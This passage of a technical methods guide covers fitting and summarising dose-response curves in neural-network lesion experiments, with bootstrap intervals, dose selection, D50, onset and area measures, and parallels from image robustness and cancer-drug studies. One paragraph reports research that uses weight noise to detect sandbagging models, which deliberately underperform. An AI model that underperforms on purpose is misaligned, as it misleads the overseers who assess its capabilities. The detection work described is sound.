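| 3.2 | 54 | 57 | 52 | 27.2% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

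The maximum-likelihood logistic curve has D50 = 0.60 and s = 2.03. At D50, accuracy is 62.5%, halfway between 100% and 25%. Accuracy doesn't reach 50% until a dose of about 0.85, so using the dose at 50% accuracy as D50 would overestimate it by 40%.

The 95% interval for D50 would be 0.56 to 0.65 if all 600 answers at each dose were independent of one another and of the answers at other doses. They aren't independent, because the same 200 questions appear under every seed and at every dose, and some questions take a higher dose than others before the model gets them wrong. A new set of 200 questions might contain more of these and shift the entire curve to the right. The seeds also differ, giving D50 values of 0.67, 0.54 and 0.60 when fitted separately.

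### Resampling questions and seeds

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would change if someone repeated the experiment. It creates many artificial data sets, fits the curve to each one, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the estimates. In their second paper, Wichmann and Hill (2001) recommend it over textbook error formulas. Those formulas assume large samples and can be badly wrong for the 4 to 10 doses and 20 to 100 trials per dose typical in psychophysics.

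They prefer the parametric bootstrap, which generates new counts from the fitted curve. That works if the curve is right and the answers are independent. For a lesioned model it would reproduce the interval that is too narrow, because its simulated answers have no questions or seeds in common. A better procedure for lesion experiments is to

1. draw 200 questions from the original 200 with replacement, and keep all the answers to each chosen question together, across doses and seeds;
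2. draw three seeds from the original three with replacement;
3. recompute the undamaged accuracy on the chosen questions, then refit the curve;
4. repeat a few thousand times.

If two tasks are compared under the same seeds, each round should use the same draw of seeds for both and record the difference between their log D50 values. An unusually damaging seed then affects both tasks, so its effect partly cancels out. Pinto similarly used the same resampled set of questions in the chat and agent settings.

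To see the effect in the worked example, suppose once a question fails, the model can only guess on it at higher doses. Suppose also that half of the questions fail at the same dose under every seed, and the other half fail at a dose that varies independently from seed to seed. The table gives large-sample approximations to the resulting bootstrap intervals.

| What varies | 95% interval for D50 | 95% interval for s |
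|---|---|---|
| Every answer, independently | 0.56 to 0.65 | 1.84 to 2.22 |
| Questions | 0.54 to 0.67 | 1.77 to 2.29 |
| Questions and seeds | 0.51 to 0.71 | 1.73 to 2.32 |

The interval for D50 is more than twice as wide in the last row as in the first. Another task with a D50 of 0.68 would seem clearly different from this one based on the first row's interval, but not based on the last row's.

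Even the last row understates the uncertainty, because three seeds are too few to show how much seeds vary. One bootstrap round in nine draws the same seed three times, and on average resampling underestimates the variance due to seeds by a third. Ten seeds would reduce that underestimate to a tenth. More questions can't make up for too few seeds, because a harsh noise pattern affects every question.

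### Choosing the doses

A pilot with a few dozen questions is enough to find the useful range of doses. The researcher can start with doses that differ by a factor of ten, find one that does almost no harm and one that reduces the model to guessing, and then space the main doses evenly on a logarithmic axis between them. The main test should not reuse the pilot questions.

Doses near the midpoint provide most of the information about D50. In the worked example, with the slope held fixed, the answers at 0.4 and 0.8 provide 70% of it and those at 3.2 less than 1%. The estimate of the slope, s, depends more on the early part of the fall. With D50 held fixed, the two lowest doses provide two thirds of the information about s. High doses contribute little to either estimate in a multiple-choice test, because lucky guesses add noise there. One high dose is still worth including to check that accuracy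 falls to chance.

Concentrating all the doses around the midpoint would therefore be a mistake. Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann (2005) similarly note that adaptive methods, which choose each new stimulus to estimate a single threshold, produce data poorly suited to estimating the whole curve.

Pinto's rule, which requires at least five doses that bracket the midpoint, is a reasonable minimum. Experiments that weren't designed for curve fitting will often fail to meet it. Of the 25 pairs of dose ranges in the data from Pinto's earlier study, only one met it.

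The most important requirement is to test doses on both sides of D50. Suppose the researcher in the worked example had stopped at a dose of 0.4, where the retained score is 0.69. A logistic curve with D50 = 0.60 fits the three lowest doses well, but so does a curve with a midpoint of 0.33 and a slope of 2.5 that levels off at a retained score of 0.5. This second curve misses the observed accuracies by at most 1 point, which is within one standard error, yet it has no D50 because it never reaches 0.5. The researcher couldn't tell from these data which curve is right, and could report only that D50, if it exists, is above 0.4.

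The same problem can affect the top of the curve. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* cautions that errors on the easiest stimuli may only mean that the experiment didn't include easy enough stimuli. Likewise, if accuracy is already below a(0) at the lowest dose, the experiment needs a lower dose. Lowering the top of the curve to fit the data would hide the early part of the fall.

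### A study with a measured floor

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, follows most of this advice but disturbs a model's text instead of its activations. Kaplanski repeatedly fed the output of GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, back to it as input for 30 steps, and halfway through inserted a passage of 20 to 400 tokens from another run. Kaplanski then grouped the texts into clusters by similarity and checked whether the disturbed run ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same starting text.

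The experiment used eight doses, with 200 runs each. As the passage got longer, the share of runs that ended in a different cluster rose from 41.5% to 67.0%. Kaplanski also compared undisturbed runs with each other and found that they ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time, because the model chooses its words partly at random. The longest passage therefore added only about 32 percentage points over this baseline. A lesion experiment needs the same control whenever the model samples its answers, since some answers will change between runs even without a lesion.

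Kaplanski used three methods to estimate the dose at which half of the runs switch. A four-parameter logistic gave 36 tokens. A mixed model, a regression that lets groups of runs differ, gave 41. A bootstrap that resampled whole families of starting texts gave a median of 52, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 242. Since all three use the same data, their agreement shows mainly that the choice of method matters little. The interval is a better guide to how precisely the experiment located the dose, and it spans a factor of 28 because there were only five families to resample. Kaplanski's rule for claiming a definite threshold requires the whole interval to lie between 20 and 400 tokens. This interval starts below 20, but Kaplanski still counts the threshold as established.

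The logistic fit shows why the ends of the curve should be fixed. Kaplanski left the bottom free, and the fit put it at 28%, well below the measured 34.7%. With the top at 69%, the curve's midpoint is 36 tokens, where 48.5% of runs switch. The same curve crosses 50% at about 41 tokens and reaches the point halfway between the measured floor and the top at about 48. Papers should specify which of these three doses they report as the half-effect dose.

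Kaplanski also applied a stricter test, which required a run to change cluster when the passage arrived and still be in the new cluster at the end. Only 16% of runs passed at 400 tokens, so the paper reports that the half-effect dose was not reached.

### Curves that do not fall steadily

Both curve forms assume that accuracy falls as the dose increases. Small rises in observed accuracy are usually noise. If two doses have the same true accuracy, near 50%, and each is tested on 600 independent answers, their observed accuracies will typically differ by about 3 points from sampling error alone. A researcher can check a larger rise by computing the difference in accuracy between the two doses in each bootstrap round and by repeating the test with new seeds.

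A rise that survives these checks may still come from how the researcher scored the runs. In a version of Kaplanski's experiment that kept the full text of each run, the share passing the stricter test fell from 51% at 1,500 tokens to 32% at 2,000, then rose to 41% at 3,000. The long passages joined several texts together, so Kaplanski repeated the test with one text copied several times and found the same dip. Identifying the new cluster three steps later roughly halved the dip. Letting the runs continue for another 50 steps reduced it from 14 points to 4, with an interval that included zero. The dip seems to depend largely on when Kaplanski measured the clusters. Because of the dip, the paper gives only a range for this outcome's half-effect dose, roughly 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, instead of a fitted value.

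Other rises in accuracy are real and informative. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) added increasing amounts of noise to models' weights. They found that ordinary models got worse predictably, while models that were deliberately underperforming could improve. They think the noise disrupts whatever holds performance down before it destroys the underlying ability.

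A fitting program can also turn an irregular curve into a precise but meaningless number. This happened when Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B towards refusing more requests. In the agent setting, the effect rose almost to its maximum, 0.995, at dose 30, then dropped to −0.005 at dose 43, where only 1% of the model's answers were still coherent. A logistic curve can't rise and then fall, so the program fitted a falling curve with its midpoint at 37.1, between those two doses.

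The midpoint in chat was 16.7, so the fit implied that the agent setting had raised the half-effect dose by 20.4, the largest increase in the study. But the observed effect first crossed the halfway level at a dose 3.6 lower in the agent setting than in chat. The bootstrap interval for the shift was narrow, from 18.9 to 21.8, because nearly every resampled data set had the same collapse and produced the same wrong curve. A bootstrap measures how much an estimate varies, so it can't detect that the curve has the wrong shape.

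Pinto excluded the case and doesn't treat −3.6 as a corrected value, since the data don't identify a shift at all. The problem came from including doses beyond the point where the output stopped making sense. Pinto doesn't blame the logistic curve, which the same program fitted without trouble in six other cases.

The cancer-drug data, which come from more than 5 million experiments, pose a similar problem. When the first fit suggested that cells grew better with more of the drug, Lavelle and colleagues refitted the curve with looser limits and kept the new fit only if it described the data better. This rule is reasonable when nobody can inspect every curve, but it would not have been enough for OLMo-2-7B, whose data follow neither a rising nor a falling curve. A lesion study has few enough curves that the researcher can plot every one, along with the share of answers still readable at each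 dose.

### Estimates without a curve form

A researcher can also estimate D50 without assuming a particular curve shape, by joining neighbouring points with straight lines. In the worked example, the retained score falls from 0.693 at dose 0.4 to 0.367 at dose 0.8. A straight line between these points crosses 0.5 at a dose of 0.603 on a logarithmic dose axis, almost exactly the fitted value, and at 0.64 on an ordinary axis. The choice of axis therefore matters when doses are far apart.

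If the scores go up and down, the line may cross 0.5 more than once. Isotonic regression removes the rises by finding the non-increasing sequence closest to the data. Whenever a score is higher than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average, weighted by the number of answers, and repeats until no rises remain. If every dose has the same number of answers, the scores 0.95, 0.70, 0.76 and 0.30 become 0.95, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.30. Interpolation then gives a single crossing unless a flat stretch lies exactly at 0.5.

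Isotonic regression assumes that any rise in accuracy with dose is noise, so it would erase the improvement that Tice and colleagues look for. It also locates D50 using only the doses near the crossing, so its estimate is usually less precise than one from a fitted curve of the right shape. It can't give a D50 beyond the highest dose tested, which is an advantage in practice.

Interpolation is most useful as a check on a fitted curve. Pinto compared interpolation with curve fitting in eight cases, and the two methods gave different directions for the shift in two of them. Pinto had already excluded both cases using a separate screen, set earlier for other reasons. Eight cases are too few to estimate how often the check would catch a bad fit, but it takes one line of code and needs no new data.

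## Half-performance dose, onset dose and area under the curve

Researchers usually compare tasks by reducing each task's dose-response curve to a single number. The common choices are the onset dose, the half-performance dose and the area under the curve. In the running example, which task is more fragile depends on which of these measures is used.

### Three summaries of the same curves

The onset dose, at which the retained score has fallen to 0.9, measures how much damage the model can take before its accuracy on a task drops noticeably. For a logistic curve it equals D50·(1/9)^(1/s), so a task with a gradual curve (small s) can have a low onset dose even if its half-performance dose is high.

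The half-performance dose, D50, is the amount of damage at which the retained score is 0.5, meaning the model has lost half of its original performance on the task.

The area under the curve is the retained score summed over a stated range of doses, usually from 0 to some limit R:

AUC(R) = ∫₀ᴿ c(d) dd

Dividing the area by R gives the average retained score over the range. The area therefore measures the model's performance across the whole range of damage, with every dose counting equally.

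| Summary | Task A | Task B | More fragile task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset dose | 0.23 | 0.62 | A |
| Half-performance dose | 1.0 | 0.9 | B |
| Area over doses 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 | A |
| Area over doses 0 to 3 | 1.31 | 0.94 | B |

Up to a dose of 1, B has the larger area because it keeps nearly its full score for most of the range. Beyond that, B adds little area, while A keeps 26% of its score at dose 2 and 16% at dose 3. The two areas are equal if the range ends at about 1.41. Two researchers who stop at 1.2 and 1.6 will therefore rank the tasks in opposite orders, even with perfect data and the same formula.

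### Median and mean tolerance

Looking at single test items makes the disagreement between D50 and the area easier to understand. Suppose each item the undamaged model answers correctly has one tolerance, the dose at which the model stops answering it correctly. If chance accuracy is zero, the retained score at dose d is the share of these items with a tolerance above d. Half of the items have failed at D50, so D50 is the median tolerance. The onset dose is the tolerance that 90% of the items exceed.

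The area under the curve over all doses equals the mean tolerance of the items. With N items, an item with tolerance t adds 1/N to the retained score at every dose up to t and nothing at higher doses, so it contributes t/N to the area. Summing these contributions over all items gives the mean.

For example, five items with tolerances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 3.0 have a median tolerance of 0.6 and a mean of 1.0. If the toughest item's tolerance were 6.0 instead, the median would stay at 0.6 but the mean would rise to 1.6. If testing stopped at dose 1, the area would be 0.6 in both cases, because an item that survives the whole range contributes only the length of the range.

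In the running example, the mean tolerance is 2.42 for A and 0.94 for B, although their medians are 1.0 and 0.9. Some of A's items tolerate very high doses, and 46% of its mean tolerance comes from doses above 3, where A keeps less than a sixth of its score. Estimating that part from a fitted curve means relying on the curve at doses far above those most experiments test. For a logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, the mean tolerance is infinite, so the area has to be calculated only up to a stated dose.

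The equivalence with tolerances holds only if a model that fails an item at one dose also fails it at every higher dose. If the model gets the item right again at a higher dose, the item has no single tolerance. The area is still the average total length of the dose ranges over which the model gets an item right, but D50 is no longer a median tolerance.

Research on adversarial examples uses the same construction. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting the share of inputs that some alteration of size ε or less can make the classifier get wrong:

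r(ε) = P(there is an x′ within distance ε of x that the classifier gets wrong)

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) describes this curve as the distribution of distances from the inputs to the classifier's nearest decision boundary. Each distance is a tolerance, and 1 − r(ε) corresponds to an accuracy curve. An adversarial tolerance is the smallest harmful change in any direction, whereas a random lesion disturbs the activations in a random direction, so an item can have a very small adversarial tolerance and still survive a lot of random noise.

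Risse and colleagues compared four training methods designed to make image classifiers robust, and found that the ranking depended on how much the images were changed. With changes of up to 1/255 of the pixel range, adversarial training had the lowest error of the four (38%), but at 8/255 it had the highest (92%, against 73% for the best method). They also checked 22 recent conference papers on adversarial robustness, of which 12 reported results at only one size of change.

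### Half of the task's own score

As in the worked fitting example, accuracy at D50 is halfway between the undamaged accuracy and chance, so it need not be 50%. The four imaginary tasks in the table all have task A's dose-response curve, so each has a D50 of exactly 1.0.

| Task | Accuracy at D50 | Dose where accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer, 95% undamaged | 47.5% | 0.93 |
| Written answer, 60% undamaged | 30% | 0.34 |
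| Four options, 95% undamaged | 60% | 1.48 |
| Two options, 95% undamaged | 72.5% | never above chance |

The doses in the last column differ more than fourfold, although the lesion removes the same share of the score from every task at every dose. A task that starts at 60% reaches 50% after losing only 10 points, while accuracy on a two-option task only approaches 50% as the model loses all ability to do it. A cutoff at 50% accuracy therefore mostly measures the task's starting accuracy and how easy it is to guess.

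Researchers who test long inputs have used a relative cutoff for the same reason. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes NoLiMa, an earlier test in which models had to find a fact in a long text without matching words to guide them. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models fell below half of their own accuracy on short texts. GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%, which is 70% of its short-text score, so it had not yet reached its half-performance length.

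### Where a decline begins

The 0.9 in the definition of the onset dose is a convention, and other studies use other levels. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini a list of word-replacement rules and measured how long the list could get while the model still made 95% of the replacements correctly. The limit was about 37 or 38 rules, but it fell to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. An early threshold like this one depends on the test conditions as well as the chosen level, so a researcher has to state both.

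An onset dose also has a larger relative error than a half-performance dose. The answers are less noisy at a retained score of 0.9 than at 0.5, but the curve is much flatter there on a logarithmic dose axis, so the same small error in the score changes the estimated dose by a larger percentage. If a researcher tests 200 written-answer questions at the dose being estimated, and the undamaged model answers them all correctly, the standard error for task A is about 16% of the onset dose but 9% of D50. For any logistic curve, the relative error is 1.67 times as large at onset as at D50.

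The onset of decline can be read from the data as the curve's knee, the point where it bends most sharply before its steepest part, but the knee and a fixed error level can rank networks differently. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) reports both measures for several small networks. Its curves plot an upper limit on a network's squared error, divided by its error without noise, against the noise level in the inputs. For a network that predicts cancer death rates, this ratio reaches 2 at a noise level of 0.05, but the knee comes at 0.41, where the ratio is 17.6. For a breast cancer classifier with noise on all its inputs, the ratio reaches 2 at 0.30 and the knee is at 0. The death-rate network is therefore the more robust of the two by the knee, even though its ratio reaches 2 at a lower noise level.

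Another problem with the knee, the point where the curve bends most sharply, is that stretching either axis of the plot moves it. A fixed level such as 0.9 doesn't depend on how the plot is drawn. The main requirement is to choose the level before seeing the curves, because when curves cross, the choice can change how the tasks rank.

### Changing the unit of dose

A researcher can state the same noise as a standard deviation, σ, or as a variance, σ². The choice changes the numbers along the dose axis but not the lesions or the answers, and it affects only some comparisons between tasks.

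| Quantity (A, B) | Dose as σ | Dose as σ² | What survives any increasing change of unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset doses | 0.23, 0.62 | 0.05, 0.39 | Their order |
| Half-performance doses | 1.0, 0.9 | 1.0, 0.81 | Their order |
| Ratio of half-performance doses | 1.11 | 1.23 | Only whether it is above 1 |
| Slopes | 1.5, 6 | 0.75, 3 | Not their size |
| Average retained score up to σ = 1.25 | 69%, 73% | 58%, 56% | Their order, if the curves don't cross |
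| Retained score at the crossing | 55% | 55% | Its value |

Measuring dose as σ² instead of σ keeps the tasks' half-performance doses in the same order, because a task that reaches half performance at a larger σ than another also does so at a larger σ². The slope changes because it describes how much the score falls for a given proportional increase in dose, and doubling σ quadruples σ². A slope of 3 can therefore be called steep or shallow only if the unit of dose is stated.

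The row for the average retained score, which is the area divided by the length of the range, shows that the ranking of A and B can depend on the unit of dose. Over the same lesions, from none up to σ = 1.25, B has the higher average if the dose is σ, and A has the higher average if the dose is σ². Squaring the dose stretches the upper part of the range, where A does better, so that part counts for more. Some choice of unit can always reverse the ranking if the curves cross within the range, but none can if one curve is above the other at every dose.

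A logarithmic dose axis instead gives more weight to low doses. Over doses from 0.1 to 3, the average retained scores are 42% for A and 29% for B on an ordinary axis, but both are 65% on a logarithmic axis. The area on a logarithmic axis also needs a lower limit above 0, because the axis has no zero. Lowering that limit adds doses at which neither task's score has fallen, which raises both averages towards 100% and makes the tasks look more alike.

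When dose is plotted on a logarithmic axis, the area under the curve over a wide enough range depends on the average logarithm of the items' tolerances. A few very tough items therefore affect it much less than they would on a linear axis. Logistic curves are symmetric on the logarithmic axis, so ranking tasks by the area over the full range gives the same order as ranking them by D50.

### When the conversion differs between tasks

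These rules apply only if the same conversion holds for both tasks. They may not hold when absolute noise is converted to relative noise, ρ, even at a single lesion site, because one task's prompts may produce larger activations there than the other's. Suppose the half-performance doses of 1.0 for task A and 0.9 for task B are in absolute units, and the activations have a root mean square of 1.25 on A's prompts and 1.0 on B's. In relative units, the doses are 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B, so A is now the more fragile task. Both orders are valid, since absolute doses measure fragility to noise of a fixed size and relative doses measure fragility to noise in proportion to the signal. A paper should therefore say which units it used and give the size of the activations on each task.

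Göpfert and colleagues studied this problem for changes to a classifier's inputs. One can measure the size of a change by its straight-line length, the sum of its absolute changes, or its largest single change. For a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat, switching between these measures only stretches the curve by a constant factor. This factor depends on the classifier's weights, so two classifiers' curves stretch by different amounts. Risse and colleagues point out that such curves can cross under one measure and not under another.

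When the classifier's boundary is curved, changing how distance is measured can also change the shape of the error curve. Göpfert and colleagues constructed a set of points that all lay at a straight-line distance of 1 from a parabola. The classifier's error jumps from 0 to 100% at a single size of change when measured by straight-line distance, but rises in several steps by the other two measures. Switching between noise and dropout in a lesion experiment is closer to this case than to a change of unit, because the two lesions disturb the activations in different ways and there may be no formula that converts one dose into the other.

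### Summing over severities in image recognition

The best-known area in machine learning comes from ImageNet-C, a test of image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, to photographs at five levels of severity. For classifier f and corruption c, let E(f, s, c) be the error rate at severity s. The corruption error is

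CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

Both sums run over the five severities. AlexNet, an older classifier, serves as a common baseline because some corruptions are harder than others. The mean corruption error is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Because the sums weight the severities equally, the formula treats the step from 1 to 2 as the same size as the step from 4 to 5, although the levels are only labels that the designers chose.

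A low corruption error doesn't necessarily mean that a classifier loses little. A classifier with an error of 10% on clean images and 40% on corrupted ones has a lower corruption error than one with errors of 35% and 50%, but it loses twice as many points. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative corruption error, which subtracts each classifier's clean error before summing:

relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

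The two measures led to different conclusions about the several years of progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a much better classifier. The mean corruption error fell from 100% to 76.7%, but the clean error fell proportionally more, from 43.5% to 23.9%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude from the relative measure that robustness had hardly changed or had even declined. The relative measure is closer to a comparison of fragility, although it counts points lost without dividing them by the score the classifier had to lose.

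A change in rank is a less suitable substitute because it depends on where a model started. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, ranked 1,174 image models by accuracy, added Gaussian noise to the images, and used each model's change in rank as the measure of its robustness. One model rose 506 places, from 1,075th to 569th, although it kept only 78% of its accuracy, which fell from 74.9% to 58.4%. Another kept 89% of its accuracy, which fell from 85.8% to 76.6%, but rose only 86 places, from 141st to 55th, because it started near the top and had little room to rise.

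### Areas over circuit size

Interpretability researchers use areas to compare methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network that perform a particular task. The usual test keeps the proposed circuit intact and lesions everything outside it. A larger circuit means a smaller lesion, so the dose falls as the circuit grows. In *MIB* (2025), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues present the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures a circuit's faithfulness as

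f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the gap between the model's scores for two candidate answers, and "nothing" is the model with every component lesioned. The formula has the same form as the retained score, with a measured floor in place of the chance level. The benchmark then defines two areas over k, the share of the network's connections that the circuit includes:

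CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR stands for circuit performance ratio and CMD for circuit-model distance. They differ when a circuit performs better than the full model, which can happen when the lesion removes components that were hurting performance. If f is 1.4 over half the range and 0.6 over the other half, CPR is 1.0, the same as for a circuit that matches the model everywhere, but CMD is 0.4. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which used both measures, recommends CPR for finding components that help the model do the task and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task. The same choice applies to a lesion study when some doses improve accuracy, because gains at one dose can offset losses at another in an ordinary area under the curve.

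The benchmark estimates both areas from ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, by joining neighbouring points with straight lines. The sizes are roughly evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis used in the paper's plots, but the integral uses k itself rather than its logarithm. The three largest sizes, 20%, 50% and 100%, therefore carry 85% of the weight. The four sizes up to 1% carry a little over 1%, although they span a third of the plotted axis.

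The full model accounts for a quarter of the weight, and its faithfulness is 1 by definition. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole network would therefore have a CMD of 0.75, not 1. Randomly chosen circuits had CMD values between 0.68 and 0.75. An integral over log k would give more weight to small circuits, which may matter most to a researcher looking for a compact explanation.

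Calculating the area under a curve also doesn't correct errors in the curve. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that the same method had found, using a different measure of faithfulness. On one group of tasks, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score performed worse on separate tests in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. For one method, the rate rose from 24% to 46% when the replacement values were means instead of values from other inputs. Testing more circuit sizes would make the area more precise but wouldn't remove this kind of error.

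### Potency and other features in cancer drugs

The half-effect dose, which pharmacologists commonly use to describe a drug, can miss differences in how cells respond. *Metrics other than potency reveal systematic variation in responses to cancer drugs* (Fallahi-Sichani, Honarnejad and colleagues, 2013) also examined the slope, maximal effect and area under the curve for 64 drugs in 53 breast cancer cell lines. These features varied systematically, some with the cell line and others with the class of drug. For instance, drugs that block the growth-control protein mTOR had unusually shallow curves, which the half-effect dose does not show.

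*Quantification of sensitivity and resistance of breast cancer cell lines* found a similar split between potency and efficacy. Drugs that target the cell's internal scaffolding or its machinery for breaking down proteins were among the most potent, but HDAC inhibitors and DNA cross-linkers had the largest maximal effects.

The HMS LINCS Center published the data behind the 2013 study under the same title. They include a clear case of two half-effect doses that disagree. The centre lists both an EC50, the dose that produces half of the drug's maximal effect, and an IC50, the dose at which the response falls to half of its untreated level. For the compound baicalein, the two cell lines compare as follows.

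| Cell line | EC50 (micromolar) | IC50 (micromolar) | Lowest response (untreated = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LY2 | 53 | 53 | 0.04 |
| ZR75B | 35 | 167 | 0.51 |

ZR75B is the more sensitive line by EC50 but the less sensitive by IC50. Its response never fell to half, so the listed IC50 of 167 is only the highest dose tested and would be clearer as "above 167".

The area under the curve combines potency and efficacy, since either an early fall or a deep one makes it smaller. *Preclinical Drug Response Metric Based on Cellular Response Phenotype* lists it as a measure of overall effectiveness. This makes the area convenient when a curve has no half-effect dose, but two tasks can have the same area for different reasons. For example, a task that keeps 60% of its score at every dose has the same area as one that keeps its full score over the first 60% of the dose range and scores zero after that.

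### Which summary to report

The onset dose suits questions about safe limits, such as how much noise can be added to a model before users notice a decline. A researcher should report it with the threshold level and the lowest dose tested, because an onset below that dose is an extrapolation.

The half-performance dose (D50) is the best default for comparing how much damage different tasks typically withstand. It needs no upper dose limit, its ranking of tasks doesn't depend on the unit of dose, and its relative error is usually smaller than that of the onset dose. Reports should give it with the chance level, the undamaged accuracy and a confidence interval. If the score never falls to the half-performance level, the report should give the highest dose tested and the score at that dose. Reports that give a ratio of two tasks' D50 values should also state the unit of dose.

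The area is the right summary when the damage will vary over a known range. Suppose a chip adds noise at level 0.5 for 90% of the time and at level 1.5 for the rest. The expected retained score is then 0.9·c(0.5) + 0.1·c(1.5), which is 70% for task A and 88% for task B. Using real frequencies as weights removes the arbitrary choice of unit and range. Hendrycks and Dietterich likewise define robustness to corruption as expected accuracy over corruptions as they occur in practice, and approximate it by weighting their severities equally. Without known frequencies, a paper should state the range, the unit and whether the dose axis is logarithmic, and check whether the order of the tasks changes when the range ends one dose earlier.

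If every task's curve is a power of one common curve, as in Wang and Bagci's model, all of these summaries rank the tasks in the same order, and the choice of summary affects only the size of the gaps between tasks. When the summaries disagree about the order, as they do for A and B, the curves must cross, and the paper should show both curves instead of a single number.

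## Sudden collapse and gradual decline

In the running example, task B keeps 97% of its score at dose 0.5 but only 4% at dose 1.5, while task A declines steadily over the same range. Quite different causes can produce the same curve, and some have little to do with how the network performs the task. The slope alone therefore can't show that B depends on one critical part that either works or doesn't, or that A depends on many parts that fail one by one. An extra measurement can usually distinguish between these causes.

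### Items that fail at different doses

Suppose a task has 100 items and a chance accuracy of zero, and the model answers each item correctly at every dose up to that item's tolerance and at none above it. The table compares two such tasks, one with tolerances spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, and the other with tolerances spread evenly on a logarithmic axis from 0.2 to 5.

| Dose | Score kept, tolerances 0.9 to 1.1 | Score kept, tolerances 0.2 to 5 |
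|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 72% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 53% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 0% | 47% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 28% |

The score collapses on task B and declines gradually on task A, although individual items fail just as abruptly in both. At the half-performance dose, the slopes are about 20 for task B and 1.2 for task A. The slope of a curve can also be used to calculate the spread of tolerances, the doses at which individual items fail. For a logistic curve with slope s, the middle 80% of tolerances span a factor of 81^(1/s), which is 2.1 for task B and 19 for task A.

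A gradual curve could also come from 100 identical items, each of which becomes steadily more likely to fail as the dose rises. The two cases give the same accuracy at every dose, so no amount of curve fitting can tell them apart. Repeating the lesion with a second noise draw can. Let c be the share of items that survive at some dose, and q the share that survive under both draws. Then

r = (q − c²) / (c·(1 − c))

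is 1 if every item has a fixed tolerance and 0 if all items are equally likely to fail. At the half-performance dose, 50 of the 100 items survive both draws in the first case, and about 25 in the second. The test works best on written answers, because lucky guesses in multiple choice pull r towards 0.

Wang and Bagci ran a similar check on damaged weights. They measured each item's survival across doses under two random seeds and correlated the results. The correlations were only 0.17 to 0.33, depending on the model. Some of the disagreement is measurement noise, since each survival score is based on a handful of doses. Even so, an item's tolerance seems to depend heavily on the random pattern of damage, and items within a task don't have a fixed order from least to most tolerant.

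An item can still fail abruptly under each noise pattern. A researcher can check this by scaling up one pattern in small steps and seeing whether the model, after first getting the item wrong, keeps getting it wrong at every higher dose. Averaging over seeds can also hide a collapse in the score. If the score drops from 100% to zero at dose 0.5 under one seed, at 1 under another and at 2 under a third, the average falls in three steps, which a fitting program will smooth into a gradual decline. Researchers should therefore estimate the slope from each seed's curve rather than from the averaged one.

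### Margins and the size of the disturbance

An item's tolerance has to come from somewhere, and the simplest candidate is its answer margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and its strongest rival in the undamaged model. Wang and Bagci derive the connection as follows. An item has margin m. A lesion at dose d changes the gap by σ(d)·ξ, where σ(d) is the typical size of the disturbance and ξ is a random number whose distribution doesn't depend on the dose. The item stays correct as long as

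m + σ(d)·ξ > 0

so its probability of survival depends only on the ratio m/σ(d). Doubling the margin has exactly the same effect as halving the disturbance.

If the disturbance is proportional to the dose, an item with twice the margin needs twice the dose to reach the same survival probability. On a logarithmic dose axis, this moves its survival curve to the right without changing the shape. The typical margin of a task's items therefore sets the position of the task's dose-response curve. The spread of margins sets the slope, because items with different margins fail at different doses, so the average of their curves falls more slowly than any single curve.

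Even when all items have the same margin, the curve doesn't drop vertically, because ξ varies between noise draws. Its steepness depends on how many rivals the correct answer has. Suppose that the lesion adds independent Gaussian noise, with size proportional to the dose, to the score of every possible answer, and that every rival lies the same distance m below the correct answer.

| Rivals | Disturbance at half performance, divided by m | Slope |
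|---|---|---|
| 1 (two options) | 1.05 | 1.7 |
| 3 (four options) | 0.81 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 (written answer) | 0.31 | 4.9 |

With a thousand rivals, the disturbance only has to lift one of them above the correct answer, so the model fails at a much lower dose. It also fails more abruptly, because the largest of a thousand random numbers is more predictable, relative to its size, than a single random number. Real rivals aren't all equally close, so a real written answer probably has a shallower curve than the last row. Still, the model's accuracy on the same knowledge can decline gradually when it picks from two options and collapse when it has to write the answer.

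These curves are flatter when margins vary. On the two-option task, the slope falls from 1.7 to about 1.2 if margins typically vary by a factor of 2.7 above or below the middle value. When this kind of noise is averaged over many draws, no mix of margins gives a two-option task a slope above about 1.9. A steeper curve means that one of the assumptions is wrong, and a plausible explanation is that the disturbance reaching the answer grows faster than the dose.

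The derivation also explains what Wang and Bagci's fragility exponent might be measuring. Their model requires −ln c(d) to be the product of a task's exponent n and a term h(d) that depends only on the damage. A function of the ratio μ/σ(d), where μ is the task's typical margin, splits into such a product only if it is a power, which gives

n ∝ μ^(−β) and h(d) ∝ σ(d)^β

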